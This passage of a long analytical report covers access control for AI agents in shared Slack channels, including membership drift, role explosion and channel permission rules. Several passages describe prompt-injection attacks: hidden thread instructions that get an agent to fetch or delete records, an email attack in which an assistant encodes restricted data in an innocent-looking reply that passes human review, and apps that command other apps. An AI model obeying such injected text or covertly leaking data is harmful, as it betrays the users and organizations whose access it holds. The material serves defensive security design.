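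Shared threads cause a different problem, because the model reads other people's messages along with the requester's. Keycard's example agent reads up to 200 earlier messages in a thread before it answers. Someone could hide an instruction among them to retrieve and delete every record. If an engineer later asks an innocent question and the model follows the hidden instruction, the software presents the engineer's token, and every permission check passes because the engineer has access. The agent is again a confused deputy, this time with the engineer's authority.

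Girouard answers that a per-user token at least limits the damage to what the engineer may do. An agent with access to everyone's records could do more damage, but one limited to the channel's permissions could sometimes do less. In the three-person channel example, the engineer could open incident notes that the channel's permissions didn't cover, so a hidden instruction could get the agent to read those notes under the requester rule but not under the channel rule. The double-check rule would apply both limits.

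Zhou and Zhang's general aim is to let information influence an agent's decisions without giving whoever wrote it any authority. Anthropic does this partly by keeping requests separate, so a colleague's new request doesn't run with the first person's accounts. But whether a colleague's remark can redirect a task already under way depends on the model, so researchers test models with misleading instructions.

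Keycard's early prototype also gave the model too much control over where messages went. The software was supposed to restrict replies to the channel where a request began, but the model could turn that restriction off. The model also chose who received direct messages. The later version takes the channel and recipient from the original request, so hidden text in a thread can't change them.

### The chief financial officer's agent

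Even a perfect check of the requester's permissions doesn't protect information from the other people who read the reply. In an example Kolhe adapts from South, a junior analyst asks about the compensation budget, and a chief financial officer's agent posts salaries. The agent acts with the officer's permissions, and South notes that it has no standard way to stay within the permissions that all the channel's members share.

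Kolhe proposes calculating those shared permissions before the agent retrieves anything. Software would look up the channel's members, find the material that all of them may open, and give the agent a token for only that material. The agent couldn't reveal the chief executive's salary because it would never have read the figure.

Kolhe prefers checking people's own permissions to scanning finished answers for sensitive content, which happens only after the agent has the data. Bhatt and colleagues, who study models trained on company documents, also point out that a scanner can recognize personal or financial details but can't tell whether an answer came from a document the reader isn't allowed to open. Claude Tag's check for sensitive content has the same limitation.

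Human reviewers can miss leaks too. Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack in which Bob hides instructions in an email to Alice, who has an assistant draft her reply. The assistant retrieves material that Bob isn't allowed to see and encodes it in the wording of an ordinary-looking reply, which Bob decodes. The attack can succeed even when people review both Bob's email and the assistant's draft. Someone who chooses "Allow with review" in Slack is in a similar position to Alice. If the assistant had checked Bob's permissions before retrieving anything, it would have had nothing secret to encode.

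Kolhe also cites four critical vulnerabilities from 2025, but they support the proposal less than the salary example does. In products from Anthropic, Microsoft and Salesforce, hidden text could make an agent send data to an attacker's web address. In ServiceNow's product, an attacker who knew only an employee's email address could pose as that employee. Kolhe says that all four systems failed to check who would receive the output. But in the first three, the recipient was the attacker's server, which was not a member of any channel. Intersecting the members' permissions might have reduced the data the agent could leak, but it wouldn't have stopped the agent from sending it. Restricting where the agent could send data would have been a more direct defense against these three attacks.

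The proposal also assumes that people should be told only information from files they have permission to open. But a finance chief who can't share the salary spreadsheet may still be free to tell a team its total budget, which may be all the analyst wanted. The audience rule withholds both the salaries and the total, because both come from a file the analyst can't open. Under personal connectors, the finance chief could review the answer, remove the individual salaries and post the total. The audience rule prevents mistakes in that review by not letting the finance chief decide what to share.

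### What the intersection costs

The audience rule also becomes more restrictive as a channel grows. Suppose each of n members is allowed to open a document with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all of them are allowed to open it is pⁿ, which is about 0.12 for 20 members and p = 0.9. If the document is available to the channel, the double-check rule lets the agent use it for nine requesters in ten, while the audience rule lets the agent use it for anyone only about one time in eight.

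| Members | All may open it if each has a 90% chance | All may open it if each has a 99% chance |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |

For a 90% chance that all 20 members of a channel can open a document, each member would need about a 99.5% chance of being able to open it. The agent can share answers that combine sources even less often. If an answer needs three documents with independent permissions, and each person has a 90% chance of being able to open each one, the agent could give that answer to the channel less than once in 500 attempts.

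Companies usually grant permissions to groups, so people's permissions aren't independent in practice. If all 20 people belong to one group with identical permissions, either all of them can open a document or none can. The probability that everyone in the channel can open it is then 0.9, the same as for one person. If they come from four groups whose permissions are independent, it is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The number of different sets of permissions in the channel matters more than the number of people.

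Bhatt and colleagues observe that company systems commonly use a few user groups to control access to many documents, so the figure for a team whose members do similar work is probably well above 0.12. A company could find its own figure by sampling the documents its agent used last month and counting how many every channel member could open.

Correlation can also reduce the share of documents open to everyone. Suppose each document is closed to exactly two of the 20 members, and the restrictions fall evenly across them. Each person may open 90% of the documents, but no document is open to everyone. So when each member may open 90% of the documents, the share open to everyone can be anywhere from 0 to 90%. That share also can't exceed the share open to the member with the least access. If a contractor may open only 5% of the documents, the agent can use at most 5% in that channel, however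 similar the other 19 people's permissions are.

Bhatt and colleagues faced the same trade-off when training models on company documents. Under their rule, a person may use a model only if they are allowed to open every document it was trained on. A model trained on everything might have no permitted users, while a model for the whole company could be trained only on documents that everyone is allowed to open.

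Their method takes each distinct access list and finds all the documents that everyone on it may open. It then adds anyone else who may open all of those documents. It chooses the resulting combination with the most person-document pairs. Microsoft uses an initial version in its Copilot Tuning product. A company training a model can choose both the people and the documents, but the people in a chat channel are there because they work together, so the agent can adjust only the documents.

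One way to reduce this drawback is to answer in private. Girouard suggests that the software check the members' permissions before posting, and send the answer to the requester by direct message if any member lacks permission to see it. Colleagues then can't correct the answer or build on it, though letting them do so was much of the reason for putting the agent in a channel.

Claude Tag already takes its audience into account in a coarser way. According to Anthropic's documentation of early December, in a channel shared with another company, Claude uses only the credentials that an administrator has attached to that channel or to shared channels specifically. It does not use members' personal connectors or credentials inherited from the workspace. Claude uses the attached credentials for anyone it answers there, including people from the other company. This rule depends only on whether the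 channel is shared, which is much easier to determine than what each of 20 people may open.

### Readers who arrive later

Software checks who is in a channel before the agent posts an answer, but the answer stays there when the membership changes. Suppose all 20 members are allowed to open an incident report on Monday, so the agent posts a summary. On Thursday, someone adds a contractor who isn't allowed to see the report. If new members can see the channel's history, the contractor can read the summary, even though Monday's check was correct.

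A permission check when an agent posts in a channel covers only the people who are members at that moment. People who join later can also read the post while it's still visible, and nobody knows in advance who they will be. The check also misses current members who later lose permission to open a report but can still read the agent's summary of it. As Zhou and Zhang note, a stored result can outlast access to its source, so checking only the original request isn't enough.

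Claude can also publish a web page and post the link in a thread. The page stays available after the session's sandbox closes, and anyone with access to the channel can open it, presumably including people who join later. If the channel is public, everyone in the workspace can open the page.

In a public channel, a strict audience rule would have to consider everyone who could join, so the agent could use only material that the entire workspace may open, however few people were in the channel when someone asked. A private channel avoids this, but the software would have to recheck old answers each time someone was invited and hide some of them from the new member.

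The agent could instead post a link to the original document, so that the document system checks each reader's permissions when they open it. People who join the channel later would still need permission to open the document, but readers would have to find the answer themselves. Girouard wrote in August 2026 that Keycard had not built a complete audience check. Girouard also had not seen any vendor demonstrate one that kept working as people joined and left the channel.

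## Does channel membership match who should have access?

The channel rule works only if the channel's members are the people who should have access. In Claude Tag, an administrator can't make up for a poor member list through the agent's settings, because Anthropic's role restriction applies across the workspace and no setting limits Claude to named people in one channel. Slack's channel settings therefore become part of the company's access control, as Tenable points out.

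Everyday actions in Slack can change what people get from the agent. The table shows the effects of these actions, according to Anthropic's documentation from early December 2026.

| Action in Slack | Effect on access | Default or safeguard |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Someone joins a public channel | The newcomer can use everything Claude has there | Anthropic advises keeping powerful credentials in private channels |
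| A member invites someone to a private channel | The newcomer can use everything Claude has there | Claude can't work in a private channel until a member invites it |
| Someone renames a channel to match a pattern such as `inc-*` | Everyone in the channel can use the pattern's bundle | Only an Owner of the company's Claude organization can attach a bundle to a pattern |
| A member adds a guest | Claude stops answering everyone in the channel | This is the default, which an administrator can loosen |
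| Someone shares the channel with another company | Claude stops answering everyone in the channel | This is also the default, and the same setting controls it |
| Someone shares the channel with another of the company's own workspaces | Claude keeps only the access that applies to all of Slack | Claude doesn't answer if the workspaces belong to different Claude organizations |

Renaming a channel can give every member more access at once, whereas joining one gives access only to the newcomer. Suppose an administrator attaches a bundle with production logs to every channel whose name starts with `inc-`, the company's prefix for incidents. Someone then renames #checkout-help to #inc-checkout. Everyone already in the channel can now ask Claude about the logs, though nobody has invited anyone or opened the agent's settings. If the channel is public and Claude isn't in it yet, Claude joins after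 the rename. In a private channel, a member has to invite Claude unless it is already there.

Anthropic warns that renaming a channel can change which name patterns it matches, and tells administrators to keep powerful credentials out of broad patterns. Administrators can also block names, such as any that contain `-confidential-`. In most setups, Claude then stays out of those channels even if they match other patterns.

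### Guests and shared channels

Anthropic's defaults are stricter about outsiders than about colleagues. When a member adds a Slack guest, such as a contractor or a client, Claude stops answering everyone in the channel and posts a notice explaining why. It resumes when the last guest leaves.

This default is safe but inconvenient for a team that works with a contractor every day. *Ad-hoc Guesting* (2008), an ethnographic study of ten people in the San Francisco Bay Area, found that exceptions to routine filled their workdays and that data-sharing tools dealt poorly with them. A team in that position will probably ask an administrator to loosen the setting. The administrator has two options:

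- "Channel only" keeps what an administrator attached directly to the channel and removes whatever the channel inherits from its workspace or from all of Slack.
- "Full access" keeps everything, and only an Owner can choose it.

Guests can ask Claude for things under either option, but they can't approve its requests for permission. Even with full access, Claude won't search the workspace or read other channels while a guest is present, because the results could include messages that the guest can't see in Slack.

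"Channel only" can remove less sensitive access and keep more sensitive access, despite its cautious-sounding name. The retailer's #checkout channel inherited ticketing and monitoring accounts and the storefront repository. An administrator had also attached the payments repository and a warehouse key that can change the checkout tables. With a guest present, Claude loses the inherited items and keeps the attached ones, so the guest can have Claude read the payments code but can't have it look up a ticket. The administrator chose the attached items for the channel, but perhaps before anyone thought of inviting a guest.

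The same limits apply when an administrator turns Claude on in a channel shared with another company. Bundles attached before the channel was shared still work there, so Anthropic tells administrators to check a channel's bundles and saved notes before sharing it. Once the channel is shared, Claude won't continue threads it was already working in or run the channel's existing routines.

Sharing a channel between two of a company's own workspaces has nearly the opposite effect. Claude ignores the bundles on the channel and its workspace and uses only those for all of Slack. If the retailer shared #checkout with its Sales workspace, Claude would lose both repositories there, along with the checkout-only warehouse key that had taken precedence over the company-wide one. Under Anthropic's rules, it would then use the company-wide key, which can read every reporting table. Claude could then answer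 the question about advertisement clicks that failed in #checkout before. An administrator who limits a channel by giving it a weaker key can lose that limit when someone shares the channel.

### Colleagues who have moved on

Claude Tag can apply these defaults because Slack records who is a guest and which channels the company shares, but Slack doesn't record whether a colleague who joined for a project last spring still needs the project's data. Membership drift is the growing gap between who is in a group and who still needs the access it grants. Researchers have studied it, or its causes, in mailing lists, file servers, door locks and banks.

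*How Users Use Access Control* (Smetters and Good, 2009) used data mining to examine more than ten years of permissions in a company's document-sharing systems. Employees rarely needed to change their permissions, but the ones they set were quite complex. Employees also belonged to more access and email groups than people had reported in earlier studies, so a company that asks employees which groups they are in may get an incomplete answer.

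Das, Bhagwan and Naldurg, in *Baaz* (2010), used software to check mailing lists for members who no longer belonged, which is similar to checking a channel's membership. The software compares two sets of groups. For example, if everyone in human resources and one person from facilities can open a folder, it flags the person from facilities. An administrator then decides whether the access is a mistake.

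The researchers compared 243 email lists, covering 115 people, with the organization chart. The software flagged 18 cases of people who might not belong on a list. Reviewers confirmed 6, called 5 intentional exceptions and rejected the other 7. An intentional exception might be someone who has just changed jobs and is still helping with the old one. The count of 6 errors may be too low, because the software looks only for small departures from a pattern and would miss a list on which most members were out of date.

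The same researchers also checked a file server with 105,682 folders, this time comparing permissions against email lists. The software flagged 11 possible security problems, and 10 were real. Those 10 gave seven people access to 1,639 folders they shouldn't have been able to open, about 1.6% of the total. Most of the errors arose when employees changed roles. In another case, someone misspelled a colleague's name and gave an unrelated employee access. The researchers then spent two days asking the owners of 276 folders who should have access, and found four security problems that the software had missed.

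These results offer some support for the channel rule. When a person's file access didn't fit the email lists, the access was wrong in 10 of 11 cases. When a person's list membership didn't fit the organization chart, the membership was wrong in only 6 of 18 cases. The comparison is rough because the two tests examined different things, but it suggests that people who write to each other tend to need the same files. The administrator had also expected email lists to reflect the server's users better than the organization chart alone. A channel may be a better guide to who works together than a list of departments, at least while its membership is current.

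### Why nobody removes them

Large organizations change too quickly for anyone to update permissions by hand. *Information Risk in Financial Institutions* (Sinclair, Smith et al., 2007) describes visits to several banks, including three weeks with the security group of one investment bank. Over a few months, a business group of 3,000 people there had 1,000 changes to its organizational structure. In another group, 158 people changed jobs within a few weeks. New and transferred employees often got the same permissions as whoever in the department had the most.

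People at the banks also told the researchers of cases in which 50–90% of those with access to a data store no longer needed it. That range comes from examples people chose to mention, so it doesn't show how common the problem was. Das and colleagues later cited it as a finding about employees at four large financial organizations, which is a stronger claim than Sinclair and colleagues made.

A review of the bank's most heavily regulated applications provides better evidence of excess permissions. The review cut most employees' permissions by 30–50%, though this somewhat overstates the excess because some employees lost permissions they turned out to need.

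For *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (2009), Bauer, Cranor and colleagues interviewed 13 people who managed door locks or file systems at two universities and three nonprofits. Six described not hearing about staff changes that should have changed someone's access. One of them, a network administrator, complained that departments kept using a former employee's account for that person's replacement. Another often found that a folder's listed owner had left the university.

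Bauer and colleagues distinguish people who decide who should have access from people who can change the settings. Those who decide often can't see the current settings, and those who can change them often don't know what they should be. One administrator tried to fix this by sending out access lists every month, but two people who received such lists checked them only once or twice a year.

A member who invites a colleague to a channel with an agent knows why that person is joining but may not know what the agent can reach. The administrator who attaches a bundle of permissions to the channel knows what it grants but may never see the invitation. If the colleague later changes jobs, neither has an obvious reason to review whether that person should still have access.

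Even with the member list, it may be hard to tell who doesn't belong. Latacora's *Gripes with Google Groups* (2018), a post by a security consultancy, observes that people rarely write down what a group is for, so when its settings look odd, "you have no idea if it was supposed to" be that way. Latacora recommends putting the type of group in its name. For example, a group whose name ends in "-team" would have only team members, and people couldn't add themselves. In Claude Tag's `inc-*` pattern, the name also describes the group, but it grants access too.

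In the doctoral dissertation *Access Control In and For the Real World*, Sinclair (2013) calls current practice "dysfunctional at best". The dissertation is based on two studies with 52 participants from four companies in finance, software and healthcare, so the problem extends beyond banks.

### How quickly a channel goes stale

None of these studies gives a monthly rate of drift. The bank's 1,000 changes don't supply one either, because a single reorganization can affect many people, or the same person more than once. A simple model can still show how a small rate adds up. Suppose a fraction m of the members who need a channel's access stop needing it each month, and nobody removes them. After t months, the share of the original members who no longer need the access is:

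1 − (1 − m)ᵗ

If 5% lose their need each month, the share after a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

| Lose their need each month | After 3 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1% | 3% | 11% | 21% |
| 2% | 6% | 22% | 38% |
| 5% | 14% | 46% | 71% |
| 10% | 27% | 72% | 92% |

The formula leaves out newcomers. Suppose a team always has 20 people who need the channel. Each month, one of them (5%) moves on but stays in the channel, and a replacement joins. After a year, the channel has 32 members, and 12 of them (38%) no longer need access. That share is lower than the formula's 46% because the newcomers all need access, but 60% more people can use the payments code than need it. An attacker who steals any of those 32 Slack logins may also be able to use the code.

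Some members never needed the access. A support lead, for instance, might have joined only to hear about outages. If a fraction q of the original members never needed access, and a fraction m of the rest stop needing it each month, the share without a need after t months is 1 − (1 − q)(1 − m)ᵗ. With q = 0.25 and m = 0.05, the share is 59% after a year.

Closing former employees' accounts helps with only part of the problem. Suppose half of the people who stop needing access do so because they leave the company, and the company promptly closes their Slack accounts. Of 100 original members, about 54 still need access after a year, 23 have left the company, and 23 have changed jobs within the company but remain in the channel. About 30% of the original members still in the channel therefore no longer need access. Bauer and colleagues describe a university that used the registrar's records to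 remove people's card access automatically when they left, but a department there still had to manage access to its own rooms.

The model also assumes a steady rate, which suits a permanent team better than a project. When a project ends, everyone in its channel may stop needing access on the same day. Das and colleagues note that people rarely revoke permissions granted for short collaborations, and a project channel can stay open long after the work is done. A company could estimate its own rate by choosing a few channels with powerful bundles and asking each team lead which of last year's members still need the access.

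### From file servers to chat channels

The causes of drift probably apply to channels too, because people change jobs whichever system grants their access. The rates may be quite different, because an old permission on a file server is easy to overlook, while an unwanted channel keeps sending messages, which gives people a reason to leave. At the investment bank, employees who reviewed their own permissions voluntarily gave up 15% of their access to applications. They explained that they "just didn't want to worry about" having access they didn't need, although they also knew that a review by their managers would follow.

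Other differences could make drift worse in channels. Joining a public channel usually takes no approval, and anyone who leaves one loses the conversation as well as the access. Someone who has moved to another team may want to keep up with former colleagues, so they can mute the channel instead of leaving it and could still ask the agent for something months later.

The mailing lists in the Baaz study are the closest match to channels, but they came from one organization with just over 100 people. Bauer and colleagues interviewed nobody at a for-profit company or a very large organization. These studies give good reason to expect drift in channels, but none of them counted stale members in Slack or Teams, so they don't show how much there is.

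Much of this evidence also counts against the requester rule, because the file-server and bank studies found errors in people's own permissions, P(u), rather than in channel membership. Seven people in the Baaz study could open folders they shouldn't have had access to, and an agent that checked only their permissions would have read those folders for them. An agent that switched from the channel rule to the requester rule would still rely on a list that may be out of date.

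The double-check rule offers more protection because both lists have to be wrong before someone gets access they shouldn't have. If a quarter of the 12 stale members in the example channel still have their old permission to read the repository, only three can get the code through the agent under this rule, compared with all 12 under the channel rule. But when a department fails to report a job change, the person may keep both the old channel and the old permission, so the two errors probably occur together more often than chance would suggest.

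### Apps in the channel

In Slack, a member can invite an app to a private channel, and the app can then read the messages there if it has the right general permission. Invitations therefore already worked as permissions before anyone put an AI agent in a channel.

*Experimental Security Analysis of the App Model in Business Collaboration Platforms* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) examined how apps in Slack and Teams could misuse their permissions. By default, any user of either platform could install an app from any source, and other people in the workspace were not notified. The researchers ran their attacks in private workspaces where they were the only members.

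In one attack, a malicious app posted in a user's name and told the Teams app for Bitbucket, a code-hosting service, to merge a proposed code change. Bitbucket's app asked for confirmation, and the malicious app replied "yes". Bitbucket's app became a confused deputy, using the user's authority on behalf of another program. Requiring the user to click a button would have prevented this, because Teams did not let apps click buttons.

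Chen and colleagues also examined 2,460 Slack apps in April 2021 and 1,304 Teams apps in November 2021. In Slack, 61% of the apps had permissions that could expose them to this kind of attack, and 23% requested permissions that would let them carry it out. In Teams, 33% accepted text commands and so were open to attack. The 61% figure is a worst-case estimate, because some apps may ignore messages from other apps.

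Some apps could read private channels without joining them. When a user's personal Slack channel contains a link to a message, Slack shows a preview. A malicious app could post a link there to a message in one of the user's private channels, then read the preview. The app needed no permission to read private channels, and the other members had no way to notice. But of the 1,640 Slack apps that didn't request access to private channels, only 11 had the permissions needed for this attack or a similar one.

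Slack and Microsoft both confirmed that the attacks worked, but neither classified them as security vulnerabilities. The companies regarded a workspace as a trusted environment and expected administrators to manage which apps people installed. The channel rule relies on a similar assumption, that everyone in the channel belongs there.

The counts are from 2021 and don't establish how many apps are exposed today. Claude Tag also gives administrators more control than the apps in that study did, because a bundle determines what Claude can reach and the credentials stay outside its sandbox. But Anthropic says that in ordinary channels, Claude can reply when an app, bot or automated workflow mentions it in a post. Claude can do this even if a company has restricted it to people with certain roles, because the restriction covers only messages that people send themselves.

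Other apps in the channel can also make requests of Claude. Bitbucket's app understood a short list of commands, whereas Claude accepts requests in ordinary language and can use any tool the channel has. In channels shared with another company, Claude doesn't reply to posts from other apps, though it still reads them as context. In the company's own channels, an administrator has to check the installed apps as well as the member list to know who can use Claude.

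## How many channels and access profiles would fine control need?

A company could match access to need more closely by using smaller channels, each for people who need the same things. Each channel would need its own access profile, A(c), which is everything the agent can reach there. Some companies that tried to match access this closely using roles ended up with more roles than users, a kind of growth called role explosion.

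### How roles multiply

A role saves work when many people do the same job. At a bank, an administrator sets up a teller role once, and every new teller gets it. But if one teller also has to approve refunds, the administrator of a strict role-based system has to create another role for that person, because people get permissions only through roles. *Report on the Survey of Role-Based Access Control (RBAC) in practice* (Condori Fernandez, Franqueira and Wieringa, 2012) lists such roles with few members as a cause of role explosion.

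The number of access profiles grows quickly when permissions depend on combinations of attributes. A firm with 8 departments, 12 projects and 3 levels of seniority has 288 possible combinations, and each could need different permissions. *Adding Attributes to Role Based Access Control* (Kuhn, Coyne and Weil, 2010) says that a large organization may need thousands of roles if permissions also depend on changing conditions such as the time of day.

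Old roles also tend to stay. *Role Sprawl*, a page by the software vendor tenfold, describes how largely overlapping roles gradually build up. An administrator who finds an unfamiliar role may leave it alone, since deleting it could stop someone from working.

### A bank with few roles and a university with many

Schaad, Moffett and Jacob described Dresdner Bank's system in *The Role-Based Access Control System of a European Bank* (2001). Until 1990, administrators set each employee's permissions by hand in each application. The new system defined a role as a job function, such as financial analyst, combined with an official position, such as group manager. With 368 functions and 65 positions, 23,920 roles were possible. The bank used about 1,300 of them for about 40,000 people, or about one for every 31. Many combinations, such as a secretary who was also a board member, didn't exist.

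The bank also avoided creating separate roles for each branch. When a financial advisor opened customer records, the software checked which branch the advisor worked in and blocked access to accounts at other branches. The bank had 1,459 branches, so giving each branch its own version of ten roles would have required 14,590 roles.

Elliott's 2018 doctoral thesis, *ORGODEX*, reports much higher ratios from a Canadian government application and a North American university. It builds on *Role Explosion: Acknowledging the Problem*, a 2010 paper by Elliott and Scott Knight.

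| System | Roles | Users | Roles per 100 users |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Dresdner Bank, 2001 | about 1,300 | about 40,000 | 3 |
| Government application, 2005 | 348 | 271 | 128 |
| Government application, 2008 | 563 | 379 | 149 |
| University, 2015 | 558 | 351 | 159 |

The university's figures nearly match the government application's 2008 figures, so both may describe the same system, and the table may cover only two organizations. The table doesn't show how common role explosion is. The survey by Condori Fernandez and colleagues doesn't settle that either, because only about 28 of the 3,801 practitioners invited completed it. For company-wide applications, 67% of respondents agreed that there were at least ten times as many users as roles, and 17% disagreed.

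Elliott doesn't consider the growth a design mistake. In an organization of specialists, many jobs have only one holder. The university has a separate role for each departmental chair, and a new chair takes over the role when the old one's term ends. The university attaches permissions to task roles, such as approving grades, and attaches task roles to job roles. People hold only job roles directly, and the 351 users had 386 direct assignments, about 1.1 each. So having more roles than users doesn't have to mean much work when someone joins or leaves, although someone still has to maintain the 2,281 permissions attached to the task roles.

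### What roles save

O'Connor and Loomis (2010), in *2010 Economic Analysis of Role-Based Access Control*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, estimated that roles saved companies about $143 per employee in 2009. Setting them up cost about $241 per employee and took 18 months on average. A company that saved $143 per employee each year would recover that cost in less than two years of use. They estimated the total net benefit to American businesses from 1994 to 2009 at $6.1 billion.

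About $111 of the $143 came from making access policies easier to maintain and certify, and only about $2 from the time administrators saved when granting permissions. One respondent said managers could understand roles named after jobs, but not the technical names of individual permissions. A profile for a channel called #checkout could help reviewers in the same way.

The estimates depend on what managers reported, and the participating companies employed only 4.5% of people working at organizations with more than 500 employees. Still, 84% of those using roles said roles had made their access policies more efficient to maintain. O'Connor and Loomis conclude that for some users and permissions, defining and maintaining roles will always cost too much. A company can therefore benefit from roles without fitting every exception into a role.

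### Deriving roles from existing permissions

Much of the cost of adopting roles comes from designing them, so researchers have tried to derive roles from the permissions people already have. In this approach, called role mining, software looks for sets of permissions that several people share and proposes each set as a role.

*Evaluating Role Mining Algorithms* (Molloy, Li and colleagues, 2009) compared nine algorithms on generated data and on eight datasets, most of them from real systems. In the largest real dataset, from firewalls that gave outsiders access to Hewlett-Packard's systems, the best algorithm covered 3,477 users with 206 roles. In another dataset from the company's firewalls, the best result was 34 roles for 35 users. Hardly any two of those users can have had the same permissions, so there was little to simplify.

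The number of roles for the 3,477 users also depended heavily on the algorithm, ranging from 206 to 2,672. Fewer roles can mean more links between people, roles and permissions to maintain. When the aim was to minimize links, the algorithm that had found 206 roles needed 16,235 links, while another that never got below 428 roles needed only 6,779.

Molloy and colleagues expect administrators to pick individual roles from the software's suggestions rather than adopt a complete set. *Role Mining with Probabilistic Models* (2012) reports that most algorithms produce artificial roles that make little intuitive sense to administrators.

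A company could similarly use software to derive each channel's profile from what its members can already open, but the software would copy old mistakes in their access. If the investment bank that Sinclair and colleagues visited had mined roles before reviewing its regulated applications, those roles would have kept much of the excess access that the review removed.

### 729 profiles from twelve bundles

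An agent might have six connectors, for code, tickets, documents, the data warehouse, monitoring and customer records. If an administrator can set each one to none, read or write, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible access profiles. A seventh connector would raise the number to 2,187.

A company would need few of the 729 possible profiles. Dresdner Bank used about 5% of its possible roles, and the same share here would be about 40 profiles, though agents may not follow the bank's pattern. There seems to be no published study of how many agent profiles organizations create, so nobody can yet say whether role explosion is happening in channels.

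Claude Tag makes it easier to create many profiles because its bundles add together. Twelve bundles, one for reading and one for writing in each service, can produce all 729 combinations. This resembles the university's system, with bundles replacing task roles and channels replacing job roles. Administrators then spend less time defining profiles and more time attaching bundles. If 200 channels each need four bundles, attaching them one channel at a time takes 800 steps.

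Administrators can also add a single connector or repository to a channel without using a bundle. This is the quickest way to handle an exception, and the channel's settings page shows where each item came from. But if administrators make forty such additions, someone may later have to reconsider each one separately.

An extra channel is more inconvenient for users than an extra role. Dresdner's employees could hold up to four roles, and all their roles were active whenever they logged in. But an agent that follows the channel rule has only the access of the channel it is in. An engineer who needs code from one channel and sales figures from another has to ask in both and combine the answers.

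This inconvenience also improves security. Designers of role-based systems intended people to activate only the roles they needed for a task, but Dresdner's system lacked this feature. Respondents to the survey by Condori Fernandez and colleagues consistently said it went unused in practice. Channels provide something similar, because asking in the tickets channel doesn't activate the agent's access to the payments code.

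### Access that a channel can't remove

Inheritance saves administrators from attaching every bundle to each channel separately, but they can't remove an inherited repository from a single channel. With ten repositories, a channel could have any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets. If the workspace grants four of the repositories, every channel has those four, and only 2⁶ = 64 sets remain possible. To take one of the four away from one channel out of 60, administrators have to remove it from the workspace grant and grant it separately to the other 59.

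Schaad and colleagues identified a similar problem when they considered whether Dresdner Bank should let managers inherit their clerks' permissions. If clerks later needed a permission that managers shouldn't have, the bank couldn't deny it only to managers, because in the standard model the researchers used, the denial would also pass down to the clerks. The bank would have to take apart that section of the hierarchy.

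Attaching a bundle by channel name can save much of this work. If the other 59 channel names start with `eng-`, one rule for `eng-*` can restore the repository to all of those channels. Each scope can have up to 50 rules, and Anthropic counts a pattern with three bundles as three rules.

The rule also covers channels the administrator may not have considered. If someone creates a public channel called #eng-interns, Claude joins it and its members get access to the repository too. Blocking that name would keep Claude out of the channel, when the administrator may only want to remove access to one repository.

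### The least-privileged member

In the earlier example of an engineer, a product manager and a designer, fitting the channel's profile to its least-privileged member left the agent with access only to tickets. A team in that position can accept a less useful agent or split the channel.

If each person is to use the agent with everything they may open among the code, sales and tickets, and nothing more, the team needs three channels:

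| Members | What the agent can read |
| :- | :- |
| Engineer, manager, designer | tickets |
| Engineer, manager | sales, tickets |
| Engineer | code, sales, tickets |

The last channel has only one member, so nobody else can steer the agent or correct its answers there. The team also has to decide where each conversation belongs, and a discussion that begins with a ticket may have to move when someone asks about sales.

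In general, the team needs one channel for each distinct set of permissions among its members. A person who may open the set S needs a channel where A(c) = S, because any other profile would leave out something they may open or include something they may not. A team of 20 therefore needs at most 20 channels, however many profiles are possible. If the members fall into two groups and everyone within a group has the same permissions, two channels are enough. The 35 firewall users who needed 34 roles would need about 34 channels.

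The team could create one channel for each system instead, which would take only three channels even for 20 people. But then the agent couldn't combine sales figures with tickets in one answer.

The company can also avoid splitting the channel by giving the designer the missing permissions directly. If nobody objects to the designer reading the sales database, the original restriction may have been unnecessary. If someone objects, the company has a good reason to keep sales data out of the shared channel. Either way, someone explicitly decides who can read the data, which an administrator might otherwise have decided implicitly by attaching a bundle.

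### Attributes and relationships

Attribute-based access control replaces many roles with rules about the person, the resource and the circumstances. A company with 30 sales regions could write one rule that lets salespeople read orders from their own region, instead of creating a sales role for each region. Dresdner's branch check worked similarly.

Rules can multiply too. Kuhn and colleagues observe that, in the worst case, n attributes could require 2ⁿ roles or 2ⁿ rules, one for each combination. TDWI's *Divide and Control* (2016), a trade article, agrees that rules tend to multiply but argues that each change can take less work. An administrator can adjust a condition without moving people between roles. O'Connor and Loomis point out that large numbers of rules are hard to analyze, and that auditors may prefer permissions that change less often.

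Someone also has to keep the attributes accurate. Dresdner's system received job data from the human resources database every night, so an employee's access ended when that person left. But the database didn't include consultants and temporary workers, so the access control staff managed access for hundreds of them by hand. Contractors in a chat channel could be missing from the staff database in the same way.

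Attribute rules are also of limited use with Claude Tag, because its tokens contain no attributes of the requester, such as a department. A channel name pattern is effectively an attribute rule that uses the name as the attribute, and anyone who can rename the channel can change that attribute.

Relationship-based access control grants access based on links between people and resources. For example, an agent might be allowed to read a repository only if the requester belongs to the team that owns it. This one rule can cover every team and repository, so the company does not need a separate role for, say, readers of the payments code. Instead, it has to maintain its team lists and ownership records, which can go out of date just as channel membership does.

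Roles and attributes can also work together. In a design by Jin and Sandhu that Elliott describes, a person's role sets their maximum permissions, and filters based on attributes then remove permissions. A channel's profile could set the maximum in the same way. The filters could then block one person's access to the payments code without a separate channel, which inheritance can't do. Anthropic's announced user-level check would have a similar effect, using the requester's own permissions as the filter.

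### A few broad profiles

A company can instead give up fine control in channels and use, for example, four profiles. One gives every channel access to tickets and general documents, and the other three add code, sales data or monitoring for the departments that need them. The company still needs only four profiles whether it has 50 channels or 500. This is close to Anthropic's advice to keep broad, low-risk tools in shared channels.

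Work that needs more access moves to direct messages, where colleagues can't see it and mistakes in the requester's own permissions matter more. The company must also be especially careful about what it treats as low-risk, because a mistake in the common profile affects every channel. If someone saves a salary spreadsheet among the general documents, anyone in the company who can use the agent may be able to ask about it.

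Some exceptions will still justify their own profile. A payments team that uses the agent every day on restricted code probably needs one, even if no other channel shares it. A support team that wants advertising figures twice a year can instead ask someone who already has them.

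## Do access reviews and approvals catch wrong permissions?

Even when a company uses few access profiles, people change jobs and stay in channels they no longer need. Companies usually look for these leftover permissions through access reviews, in which a manager or owner periodically confirms or revokes people's access. Many agents require a similar but faster decision when they pause mid-task for someone to approve the next step. Both checks rely on a person to notice that something is wrong and say no.

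### How an access review runs

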